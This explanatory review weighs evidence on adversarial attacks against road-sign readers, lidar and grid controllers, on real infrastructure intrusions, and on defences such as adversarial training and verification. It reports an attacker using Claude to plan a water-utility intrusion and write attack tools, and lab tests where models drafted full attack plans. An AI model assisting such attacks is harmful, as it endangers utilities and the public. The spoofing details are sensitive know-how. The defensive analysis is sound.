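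Three drives are not many. An attack that really worked half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Some of the 28 failures could therefore hide a moderate success rate, but 84 drives without a single success make it unlikely that many do. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This looks generous, because it treats one model as typical of its whole brand and counts five brands when they tested four. (They listed a fifth car to avoid identifying the vulnerable one.)

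The test speed was only 5 mph, for safety. At that speed, a car took about 22 seconds to reach the sign from its starting point about 50 metres away. At 30 mph it would take less than 4 seconds and the camera would have far fewer chances to read the sign, so the attacks might work better at normal speeds.

### What changes when a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues investigated the low success rate and found that most of the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking typically holds a detection for less than three seconds.

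An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car like this has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are n such moments and the attack hides the sign at each with probability h, independently of the others. The chance of hiding it throughout is

hⁿ.

With h = 0.9 and n = 10, this is 35%. A paper that counted camera frames would report a success rate of 90%, but the driver would still get the correct warning about two times out of three.

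Memory has the opposite effect on false signs, because the car only has to detect one once. If the attack works at each moment with probability a, its overall chance is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 65%. A weak attack that adds a sign can be more successful than a strong attack that hides one.

When Wang and colleagues applied their own version of this reasoning to earlier results, some published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The simple formula underestimates the success of attacks that hide signs because it treats successive moments in a drive as independent, when a pattern that works at 30 metres will probably also work at 29.

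Some cars remember stop signs, which is a good reason to distrust attack success rates based on single frames. But this memory does not explain the results on the four cars very well, since the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car the attacks fooled has it. A simpler explanation is that attack patterns computed on public models mostly did not transfer to the manufacturers' own models.

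These tests covered only hidden signs. The 6.67% figure is no reassurance about false signs, because memory makes those more effective. The figure also does not apply to other functions that rely on a camera. Researchers have attacked lane detection, for example, but according to Wang and colleagues there was still a notable lack of large-scale studies of how such attacks affect commercial driving systems.

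### False echoes in a laser scanner

Most robotaxis also carry lidar, a scanner that fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. The scanner repeats this in many directions to build a cloud of points, which a learned detector searches for cars and people. An attacker with a laser can send false echoes that make the detector report an object that isn't there or miss a real one.

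Early research mostly attacked a single lidar scanner, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better equipment, they could place more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier work. They could reliably draw a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16, although most earlier studies had assumed that attackers could do this.

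Several newer scanners vary the time between pulses at random, mainly so that scanners on nearby cars don't interfere with each other. This also stops an attacker from predicting when to send a false echo, and a timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres. Sato and colleagues measured the effect on real scanners and used those measurements to simulate a false car up to 14 metres ahead. They then tested one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five datasets.

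| Training data | False car detected, fixed timing | False car detected, random timing (average for five scanners) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

Random timing protected some versions of the detector well but barely helped others. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data recognised a car from as few as 10 points, so even a badly scattered false car fooled them. That sensitivity helps them detect real cars that are far away or partly hidden, so a manufacturer can't simply remove it by retraining. Systems with the same scanner and network design can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on their training data.

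Some scanners instead mark their pulses with a fingerprint, probably by sending them in pairs with a particular gap, and ignore echoes that lack it. An attacker occasionally matches the gap by chance, which let Sato and colleagues change about 100 points. That is enough to make most detectors see a car that isn't there, so the fingerprint reduced the success of attacks that add false objects by only 3% on average. Hiding a real car requires changing nearly all of its points, and the fingerprint reduced the success of those attacks by 63%.

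Random timing is less useful against attacks that hide objects, because the attacker can send pulses so rapidly that almost every measurement picks up a false echo, no matter when the scanner fires. Sato and colleagues used this method on real vehicles, and a detector missed all five cars ahead for more than ten seconds.

### A pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h

Until recently, all spoofing attacks on LiDAR scanners took place at short range, and the scanners were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that finds a distant scanner and keeps a laser aimed at it. On a private road, the device began attacking a car's scanner from about 110 metres away as the car drove towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h.

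With a scanner that had no fingerprint, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The braking distance at 60 km/h is 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a car travelling at that speed and relying on this scanner alone could not have stopped in time.

Sato and colleagues developed a stronger attack for scanners that use a fingerprint. The attack uses partial knowledge of the scan, and its results need to be compared with the same detector's performance when it is not under attack.

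| Distance to the pedestrian | Missed without an attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |

The attack was very effective beyond 40 metres but made no measurable difference between 20 and 30 metres. At that range, the detector already missed the pedestrian about half the time without the attack, which is a safety concern in itself. The researchers attribute the attack's weakness at short range mainly to their device sometimes failing to detect the scanner's light, and they expect better equipment to fix this.

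No software was driving the car in the 60 km/h tests. In a separate test, a small vehicle drove itself using Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and hit it at up to 5 km/h. When the researchers created a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed still while the attack lasted.

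This collision is the most complete result in the study, from false echo to physical impact, but it probably involved no learned detector. Autoware found obstacles by grouping points that lie close together, a conventional geometric method. If the points on a car disappear, it makes little difference whether the detector is a neural network or an ordinary algorithm.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malware inside the scanner, describes attacks from outside as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because they need precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact. However, the tests at 60 km/h show that a motorised device can keep its aim on a straight, flat road when the attacker knows the scanner's height, and the high-speed pulses remove the need for exact timing. Bends, hills and passing lorries would still interrupt the attack, and the attacker has to leave conspicuous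 equipment at the roadside.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that earlier defences were not enough to prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian, because a jammed point cloud is nearly random and does not contain the information needed to recover the scene. Its method tries to reconstruct the scene from the full light signal the scanner receives, before the scanner reduces it to points.

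*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacks a different function, the vehicle's estimate of its own position. A vehicle can make this estimate by matching each laser scan with earlier ones, and well-placed false points shift the match. Older attacks often failed in cities and buildings, where the many real features outweigh the false ones. The new attack changes its false points over time and succeeds more often there. As a defence, the researchers check the position estimate against the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser can't reach.

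### Why the success rates differ so much

| Test | Attack | Result | Main limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated I-SIG junction | One false car | Total delay up to 68.1% higher | No real traffic or road staff |
| Simulated city with learned signals | 30 drivers, each claiming to be up to ten cars | Other drivers wait about 62% longer | One type of controller |
| Academic sign-reading models | Printed patterns | 51.6% success on average | No complete car |
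| Four cars as sold | The same methods | 6.67% success | 5 mph, hidden signs only |
| Private road, up to 60 km/h | Laser hides a pedestrian | At least 96% success down to 20 m | Software not driving, one type of sensor |
| Private road, up to 5 km/h | Laser hides an inflatable car | Collision | Open-source system, older scanner |

As tests become more realistic, success rates fall steadily for road-sign attacks but not for laser attacks. This is because a printed pattern has to trigger an error in a particular network, and the attacker doesn't know which network is in the car. A laser that swamps the scanner destroys the information before it reaches any network, so the attacker needs to know much less about the model.

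Sato and colleagues also chose the scanners and detectors for their laser tests and knew how both worked, while Wang and colleagues tested whatever the manufacturers had installed. The laser study did not include a production car, so it has no figure comparable to the 6.67%. A robotaxi that also has cameras and radar might well detect the pedestrian with those sensors.

Tekeste and colleagues distinguish the robustness of a model, which is whether its output stays correct under attack, from the safety of the whole system. For example, a research model may miss a sign in most frames while a car that remembers signs still warns the driver. A system can also be unsafe when its model is right in most frames, since a false wall needs to appear in only a few to make a car brake hard.

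The traffic-signal results are harder to place on this scale because they come only from simulation. Road staff who saw a junction jam for no apparent reason could switch the lights to fixed timing, which ignores reports from cars. Neither simulation includes this response, so both probably overstate how long the delays would last.

Results from roads are also a poor guide to railways, ports and air traffic control, which use different inputs. Conventional railway signalling detects trains with equipment on the track rather than relying on reports from the train. Ships and aircraft are more exposed in one respect, because they rely on satellite navigation, whose signals attackers have already falsified outside the laboratory.

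## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker fooling a learned controller in a power grid, a waterworks or a transport network. Such a case would most likely appear in MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE), the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, or the reports that governments publish after attacks on infrastructure. These sources document many real attacks of other kinds.

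### What the catalogues contain

An early version of MITRE's list of case studies, *Case Studies Page*, has 11 entries. They include attacks on a chatbot, translation services, malware detection and facial recognition, but none on the controls of a plant or grid. By September 2025 the list had 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that contributed more than 20 case studies and widened the coverage of language models and AI agents.

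Many of these case studies are not crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the catalogue and found problems with calling its cases "real-world". In some, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. MITRE now grades each technique as feasible (it has worked in research), demonstrated (it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system) or realized (a real attacker has used it). Most of the attacks on controllers and monitors in earlier sections would count only as feasible.

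Criminals do fool models when it is profitable. MITRE describes an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. That system controlled access, whereas most plants still use passwords for this.

Counting "AI incidents" at utilities would also be misleading, because some are attacks that used AI rather than attacks on a utility's AI. One example in the OECD's incident monitor is *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026).

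### False signals without a learned model

The best-known false readings in industry came from Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Stuxnet already controlled the PLCs and used false readings to hide the sabotage from the operators. It recorded readings during normal operation and replayed them while it changed how the centrifuges ran.

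A replay is more convincing than the frozen tank level in the first section, because a recording contains the usual ripples and sensor noise. A learned monitor might not have helped much at Natanz, because one trained on normal data would probably have accepted a recording of normal data, as long as the attackers replayed all the related readings from the same period.

Satellite-navigation spoofing, by contrast, needs no access to the victim's computers. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a false signal that arrives a microsecond late adds that much to the calculated distance from that satellite. Many receivers check whether the distances agree, but an attacker who shifts them all consistently can pass this check, much as false data of the form Hc pass a grid's residual check.

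Ships and aircraft have encountered spoofing in the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and the Baltic, mostly near conflicts. Counts of affected vessels and flights can overstate spoofing because they often include jamming, which drowns out the real signals. A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost its position, whereas a spoofed one shows a wrong position as if it were correct, so only spoofing is a false reading in the sense used here.

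Spoofing shows that attackers falsify sensor signals from outside the vehicle, over large areas, and that vehicles accept the false signals. It does not exploit a trained model, because the receiver calculates its position with ordinary geometry. However, a learned autopilot that relied on the same receiver would get the same wrong position.

### Seizing the controls in Poland and Minnesota

On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, every farm had a remote-access device that was reachable from the internet and accepted a password with no second factor. Much of the equipment behind it still had its factory-default passwords. The attackers logged in, corrupted the software on some controllers and deleted the files on others.

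The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. Some of the computers that display a substation's status did not use the usual administrator password. The attackers failed to break into these computers and did not damage them.

CERT Polska says the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. But The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska and the minister may be talking about different targets, since CERT Polska's calculation covers only the farms. The attackers also tried to wipe the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software stopped them.

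The attackers did more at a smaller heat-and-power plant, though this part of the attack became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm, across a private mobile network that energy companies trusted, to a controller with a default password. After 11 days in the plant's network, they stopped several PLCs and set a new password to lock the operators out. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff restored the PLCs from backups, and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant kept their heating.

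The attack on Minnesota's water systems on 26 and 27 July 2026 was similarly direct. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it affected more than 30 systems and names four cities that described the effects publicly. Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that the attackers shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. For a time the city had only the water in its tower. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, the tower usually holds enough for two days, and staff restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The larger city of Plymouth found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them from the mobile network and ran the system by hand.

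The figure of 30 includes every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not customers noticed. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Sabin's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, where officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution.

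Governments have taken longer to name the attackers than to describe the damage. The Record reports that the Polish attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July, but CERT Polska did not say who attacked the smaller plant. US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The federal government had not officially confirmed this by early August.

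None of these accounts describes attackers stopping a machine by deceiving a model. Sabin says a reported attack on a British power plant led to a four-day shutdown, but it is impossible to tell whether the attackers deceived a model, because neither the type of plant nor the equipment involved is public.

### When the attacker has the AI

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models mainly to process stolen data.

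The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the office network, Claude identified a server that linked that network to the plant's control systems and rated the server as a valuable target. It then generated lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems by another route.

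Dragos concludes that the AI supplied speed and background knowledge rather than any new way of attacking industrial equipment. The company sells monitoring for OT networks, so a more dramatic finding might have suited it better, which makes this one easier to believe. Its advice that passwords and firewalls are no longer enough does suit its business, and in this case a password was enough to keep the attacker out of the server.

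*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes a wider campaign. Attackers searched for Siemens PLCs exposed to the internet, many with default or minimal login protection, and used AI-generated scripts that could read and change the data inside them. The five US agencies judge that the attackers were probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. They list accidents and equipment damage as possible consequences, not as events that had happened.

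The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software so that security staff would overlook them. The disguise might also get past a machine-learning monitor on the network, but the agencies do not describe a perturbation calculated to fool a model.

An attack can be both AI-assisted and a direct seizure, since an attacker may use AI to prepare and then take over the controls directly. Sabin writes that the type of device in the Siemens warning played a key role in the attacks on US water systems. If AI-written scripts helped to stop the plant in Braham, Minnesota, that attack belongs in both groups, but the agencies do not mention Minnesota in their advisory.

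Newer models may be able to plan more of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a security vendor, gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three of them succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. This was a laboratory test, and no model had to carry out its plan against a working plant.

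### Why are there no known cases?

One explanation is that few learned systems control equipment directly. Most of the learned tools described in the first section forecast or advise instead. Waterfall Security Solutions, a vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Nobody seems to have published a count of learned controllers, but suppose, as a guess, that one in a thousand of the plants attacked had one. At the 2025 rate, attackers who chose plants without regard to this would hit such a plant about once every 18 years, and even then they might steal a password instead of manipulating the controller.

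Companies have used machine learning to detect intruders on ordinary computer networks for years, so attackers have had plenty of chances to fool it. Yet *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. A scarcity of targets is a weaker explanation here. The paper argues that real attackers lack access to the model, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of it are more practical.

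There is much more direct evidence of attackers using simpler methods. The attackers in the Polish case used default passwords and logins without a second factor. The Siemens campaign looks for the same weaknesses, and the attacker in Monterrey tried to guess a password. It is less clear how the intruders got into the Minnesota systems, but Braham's mayor says in The Bond Buyer's *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks* that they used two internet ports and that "anyone who was on those ports got hit." His account suggests that the intruders searched for exposed systems rather than studying each plant.

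The lower effort of crude methods best explains why attackers who want quick, visible disruption choose them. It explains less about a saboteur who wants the damage to look like wear, because stopping a PLC would be too obvious. Disguised sabotage is also the least likely to become public, so the known cases probably overstate how much attackers prefer crude methods.

Poor records could hide some attacks on models. At the smaller Polish plant, staff first blamed a contractor for the shutdown, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day. The attackers had destroyed the controller they came through, and the staff had unknowingly erased the logs on the PLCs by resetting them. The investigation took more than three months and depended on one router that happened to keep its logs after a reset. Investigators nearly missed this attack even though it stopped a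 turbine, so they could easily miss one that made a learned controller waste 3% of its steam.

Secrecy makes real cases harder to find. Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* notes that state law keeps reports of individual cyberattacks out of public view. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format for recording AI failures in telecoms and energy. The format would make cases easier to compare, but it would not require anyone to disclose them.

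None of this is evidence about what plants record from their models. Readings stored in the historian may not help either, since they may be the false ones. If the historian shows a tank level of 2.00 metres when the true level was 2.04, an investigator needs a second sensor or a separate calculation of the level to tell that someone altered the reading, even if the plant has a perfect log of everything the model received.

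The incidents therefore most strongly support the explanation that intrusion is easy. The scarcity of learned controllers is probably also part of the reason, though the evidence for it comes from a handful of known installations. Missing records are a reason to doubt that the true number of cases is zero, but they don't suggest that there are many.

### What cheap intrusion means for laboratory attacks

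Critics often object that laboratory attacks give the attacker too much access. The real incidents answer part of this objection.

| What laboratory attacks often assume | What the real incidents show |
|---|---|
| A position inside the plant network | Attackers had one at the smaller Polish plant |
| Time to study the plant | 11 days there, and suspicious activity from March 2025 at the larger heat plant |
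| The ability to read and change data | US agencies describe scripts that do both inside PLCs |
| A copy of the learned model, or free use of it | No known example |
| A reason to deceive the model rather than stop the equipment | No known example, though Stuxnet deceived operators |

Access to the network and its data is therefore a realistic assumption, at least at badly protected plants. None of these cases yet supports assuming access to the model. Such access may come soon, because Dragos researchers quoted by TechTarget say several groups now steal configuration files and alarm data and map how control loops work. An attacker could use similar data to train a substitute model, although the substitutes in the FEVA-ICS tests were much less useful than direct queries.

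Attackers with this access also have less reason to manipulate a model. The Polish attackers could perhaps have altered readings for 11 days, but stopping the PLCs was simpler and worked at once. A laboratory attack that requires control of every sensor message is useful to an attacker only if it achieves something that a stop command does not, such as damage that nobody notices for months. Experiments that measure only lost reward or missed alarms do not show whether it would.

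Attackers could turn to deceiving models more often as operators replace default passwords and take their controllers off the internet, because breaking in would be harder. Those measures would not stop someone from warming the air beside a thermometer or transmitting a false satellite signal, since neither requires logging in.

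## Does hardening the model itself work?

Some false readings will get past any password policy, so a plant's engineers may also want a model that handles them better. They can train the model on inputs altered by attacks, or try to prove a limit on how far a false reading can move its output. Researchers have also proposed easier additions, such as filters and detectors, but these tend to fail once the attacker knows about them.

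### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training chooses a model's internal numbers, θ, to make its average error on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training instead chooses θ to

minimise the average of [the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with no reading changed by more than ε.

The loss L measures how wrong the output is when the right answer is y. The maximum inside the brackets represents an attacker changing the input to increase the loss, and the minimum outside represents the designer choosing θ to reduce it. In practice, for each batch of examples, the training program uses a gradient method to find a change to each example that raises the loss, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed examples.

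The model learns to resist changes only up to ε. It learns only from the changes that the search finds, because nobody can calculate the true maximum for a large network. Training with a weak search can therefore produce a model that withstands that search but not a better attack. A thorough search takes a lot of computation, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning that the computation required can make adversarial training impractical where resources are limited.

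For a controller, the designer can train an attacker alongside it:

the maximum over θ of the minimum over φ of J(θ, φ).

Here J is the controller's total reward and φ stands for the attacker's internal numbers. In theory, the controller and attacker improve together until neither can gain any more. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* sets out this form but does not use it, citing evidence that training the two in turn is slow and adds no robustness. The researchers instead trained an attacker once, froze it and then trained the controller against it. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) treats attack and defence as a game and proves that it has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. It does not prove that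 training will reach that equilibrium.

### Grid agents that trained with an opponent

In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) describe an opponent they built for a competition in the Grid2Op simulator. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten power lines for four hours, favouring lines that were more heavily loaded than usual. An agent scored 0 for doing nothing and 80 for keeping the grid running to the end.

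The agent that coped best with the opponent had trained with it, and scored 71 without attacks and 61 with them. A strong agent from an earlier competition that had no opponent fell from 58 to 19. Adversarial training may explain the difference, but different teams built the agents, and another agent that trained with the opponent fell from 74 to 45. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that one strong agent without such training is not enough for a firm conclusion.

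They also ran a test that the agents had not trained for, simulating the loss of each of the ten lines at every time step and checking for overloads before the agent could respond. Whichever line failed, the best agent left the grid less exposed than a simple baseline program did. Two other agents that had trained with the opponent did no better than the baseline, although they may have been good at responding after a line failed.

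The study with the frozen attacker gives a cleaner comparison, because it trained the same agent in four ways. Scores run from −100 to 100, and an agent that does nothing on a grid without attacks scores 0.

| Agent trained against | No attack | Random line cuts | Cuts favouring loaded lines | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | −72 | −73 | −77 |
| Random line cuts | 42 | −60 | −51 | −86 |
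| Cuts favouring loaded lines | 45 | −69 | −55 | −83 |
| Trained attacker | 56 | −24 | −16 | −39 |

Training the agent against cuts that favour loaded lines, as in the competition, helped against those cuts but did not protect it from a trained attacker. Training against the trained attacker helped in every column. Under that attack, the agent trained this way kept the grid running for about 28 hours of a three-day test before a blackout, compared with about 4 hours for the ordinary agent.

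The score of −39 is probably also too favourable, because the attacker had learned its tactics on the original agent. The researchers did not train a new attacker against the hardened agent, as a determined opponent would.

In all these tests, the opponent cut lines and the agents received true readings. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, falsified the readings instead. Their agent sets inverters, batteries and other equipment once an hour to keep voltages on a 123-bus network between 95% and 105% of the nominal value. The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value, enough to make a voltage at one end of this range appear to be at the other.

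They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent with 20 steps. The table shows the average reward (closer to zero is better) and, in brackets, the number of voltage violations in 50 simulated days.

| Agent trained against | No attack | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.1 | −23.3 (3,000) | −20.0 (5,437) |
| One-step attack | −6.9 | −9.4 (0) | −10.4 (257) |
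| 20-step attack | −6.7 | −9.2 (0) | −8.5 (0) |

Training on the weaker attack prevented about 95% of the violations that the stronger one caused in the ordinary agent. Protection carried over much better here than between the line-cutting opponents, but these two attacks are also far more alike, with the same kind of gradient and the same limit of 0.1. The agent that had no violations at all faced only one attack it hadn't trained on, and that was the weaker one. Chung and Zhang did not test larger errors or an attacker trained to plan over a whole day.

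In both studies, hardening did not reduce performance when there was no attack, whereas some of the simulated walking robots described earlier showed a trade-off between robustness and performance without an attack. Chung and Zhang suggest that training under attack makes an agent explore more of the situations it might meet. The line-switching results are consistent with this. Extra training time alone does not explain them, because agents that trained for as long against random cuts gained almost nothing.

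Other recent results are harder to interpret. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), agents trained with an opponent on a five-substation grid earned lower but steadier rewards during training. The paper takes this steadiness as a sign of robustness, though it does not show how an agent would handle an unfamiliar attack. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that none of twelve variants of one agent finished a run on a 14-bus grid with an opponent, and that they survived about 5% of the time steps on average. In the FEVA-ICS benchmark, adversarial training helped only one of the two learned monitors.

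### Proving how far an output can move

A robustness certificate is a proof that no input change below a stated size can alter a model's output beyond a stated limit. It covers every attack within that size, including those nobody has thought of. One way to get such a proof is to calculate bounds on the network's output over a range of inputs.

Suppose a small network reads how far the tank's level is above its set point, x, and orders the level lowered by

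max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) centimetres.

Most modern networks contain many of these max(0, ·) units. A unit is "on" when the number inside is positive and "off" otherwise. If the sensor may be wrong, x could be anywhere between 2 and 4. The first unit then gives between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3, so the output must lie between 2 − 3 = −1 and 4 − 1 = 3. This bound is correct but very loose, because the output is exactly 1 for every x in this range. The bound pairs the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, and no single x produces both.

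A better method keeps each unit as a formula in x. Both units are on throughout the range, so the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. Units that are on for part of the range and off for the rest are harder to handle. A verification program can enclose such a unit's output between two straight lines, which is fast but gives a loose bound, or treat on and off as separate cases, which is exact but slow. With 300 such units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though good solvers can rule out most of them in groups. If a fast bound goes outside the safety limit, the program can't tell whether the network is safe, and the result is "unknown".

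In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) used the exact method on networks that label a grid's operating point safe or unsafe. Their smallest example has 9 buses, a wind farm producing up to 300 megawatts and a load of up to 200 megawatts. If no change of up to 1% of each input's range can alter an operating point's label, the label will stay the same even when the reported wind power is wrong by 3 megawatts, the load by 2 megawatts and the generators by 1% of their own ranges, all at once.

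They also calculated the most wind power that two versions of the network would ever label safe. The true limit was 277.5 megawatts, but the first calculation gave 292 and 297, so both networks seemed to accept unsafe conditions. These figures came from inputs that the grid could not produce, with high wind power, no demand and no generator able to absorb the surplus. Excluding such inputs lowered the figures to 271 and 267 megawatts, below the true limit. An operator could rely on the lower figures only if other software rejects impossible readings, because an attacker could send them.

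Verification measures a network's robustness but doesn't improve it. On a more complicated case with 162 buses, the network mislabelled 9.5% of test points before any attack. Changing the inputs by 0.1% of their ranges could make it mislabel another 4.2%, and a change of 1% (5 megawatts for each of the three wind farms) raised this to 31.6%. Training on such failures can help, though. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of them to the training data for the 9-bus network, its accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test points whose label could be wrongly flipped by an input change of up to 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

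Size is the main obstacle to exact proofs. For a network of four layers with 100 units each, the solver had not produced an answer after 50 minutes. After the researchers removed 80% of the network's connections, which did not reduce its accuracy on test data, the solver took 22 seconds.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, have since extended verification to grids of up to 793 buses. Their networks replace a slow program that finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. Training penalises the worst violation that any permitted input could cause, estimated with bounds that are quick to compute but loose. After training, a slower method splits the problem into cases to tighten the bounds. The researchers say they are the first to verify all operating limits for networks on grids of this size. The networks are still small,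 with three layers of at most 250 units, so the result is little evidence about the large networks that process camera images.

"Verified" here means that Giraud and colleagues have calculated a guaranteed upper bound on how badly the network can break each limit. That bound can be above zero, so a verified network may still break a limit.

The proof covers every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, but it only shows that the settings suit the loads reported to the neural network. If a town draws 100 megawatts and an attacker reports 80, the network will produce settings for a town that draws 80. The real grid may then be overloaded even though the proof is still valid.

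### Averaging over random noise

Another kind of certificate, from a method called randomised smoothing, does not require any analysis of the network's interior, so it also works for large networks. The program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label appears with probability p, no input change smaller than

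r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and for 99% it gives 2.33.

For a tank monitor with σ = 2 cm and p = 99%, r is about 4.7 cm, which is a useful guarantee for a single sensor. But r limits the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), so if an attacker shifts 100 sensors equally, the guarantee only covers shifts of less than half a centimetre each. The program also estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

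For a controller, the program can average the actions instead of counting votes, which limits the steepness discussed earlier. The average action can change by at most about 0.4 × (range of possible actions) / σ for each unit by which the reading is falsified. If the equipment can move the level by −10 to +10 cm per step and σ is 5 cm, falsifying the reading by 1 cm changes the average action by at most 1.6 cm. However, the controller now works from readings deliberately blurred by 5 cm, which makes fine control harder.

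### Why bounds grow over many steps

The certificates described so far cover one decision, while a controller may make thousands in a day, each starting from a state that earlier decisions affected. The tank with a gain of 0.5 and a sensor error of up to 5 cm shows what can go wrong when someone extends a one-step bound. Suppose the true deviation is at most w. The reading is then off by at most w + 5, the correction is at most 0.5 × (w + 5), and adding the two gives a new limit of

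w + 0.5 × (w + 5) = 1.5w + 2.5.

This calculation leaves out that the correction usually reduces the deviation. Including this effect gives a new limit of 0.5w + 2.5.

| Steps | True worst deviation | Bound that ignores the correction's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 2 | 3.8 cm | 6.3 cm |
| 5 | 4.8 cm | 33 cm |
| 10 | 5.0 cm | 283 cm |

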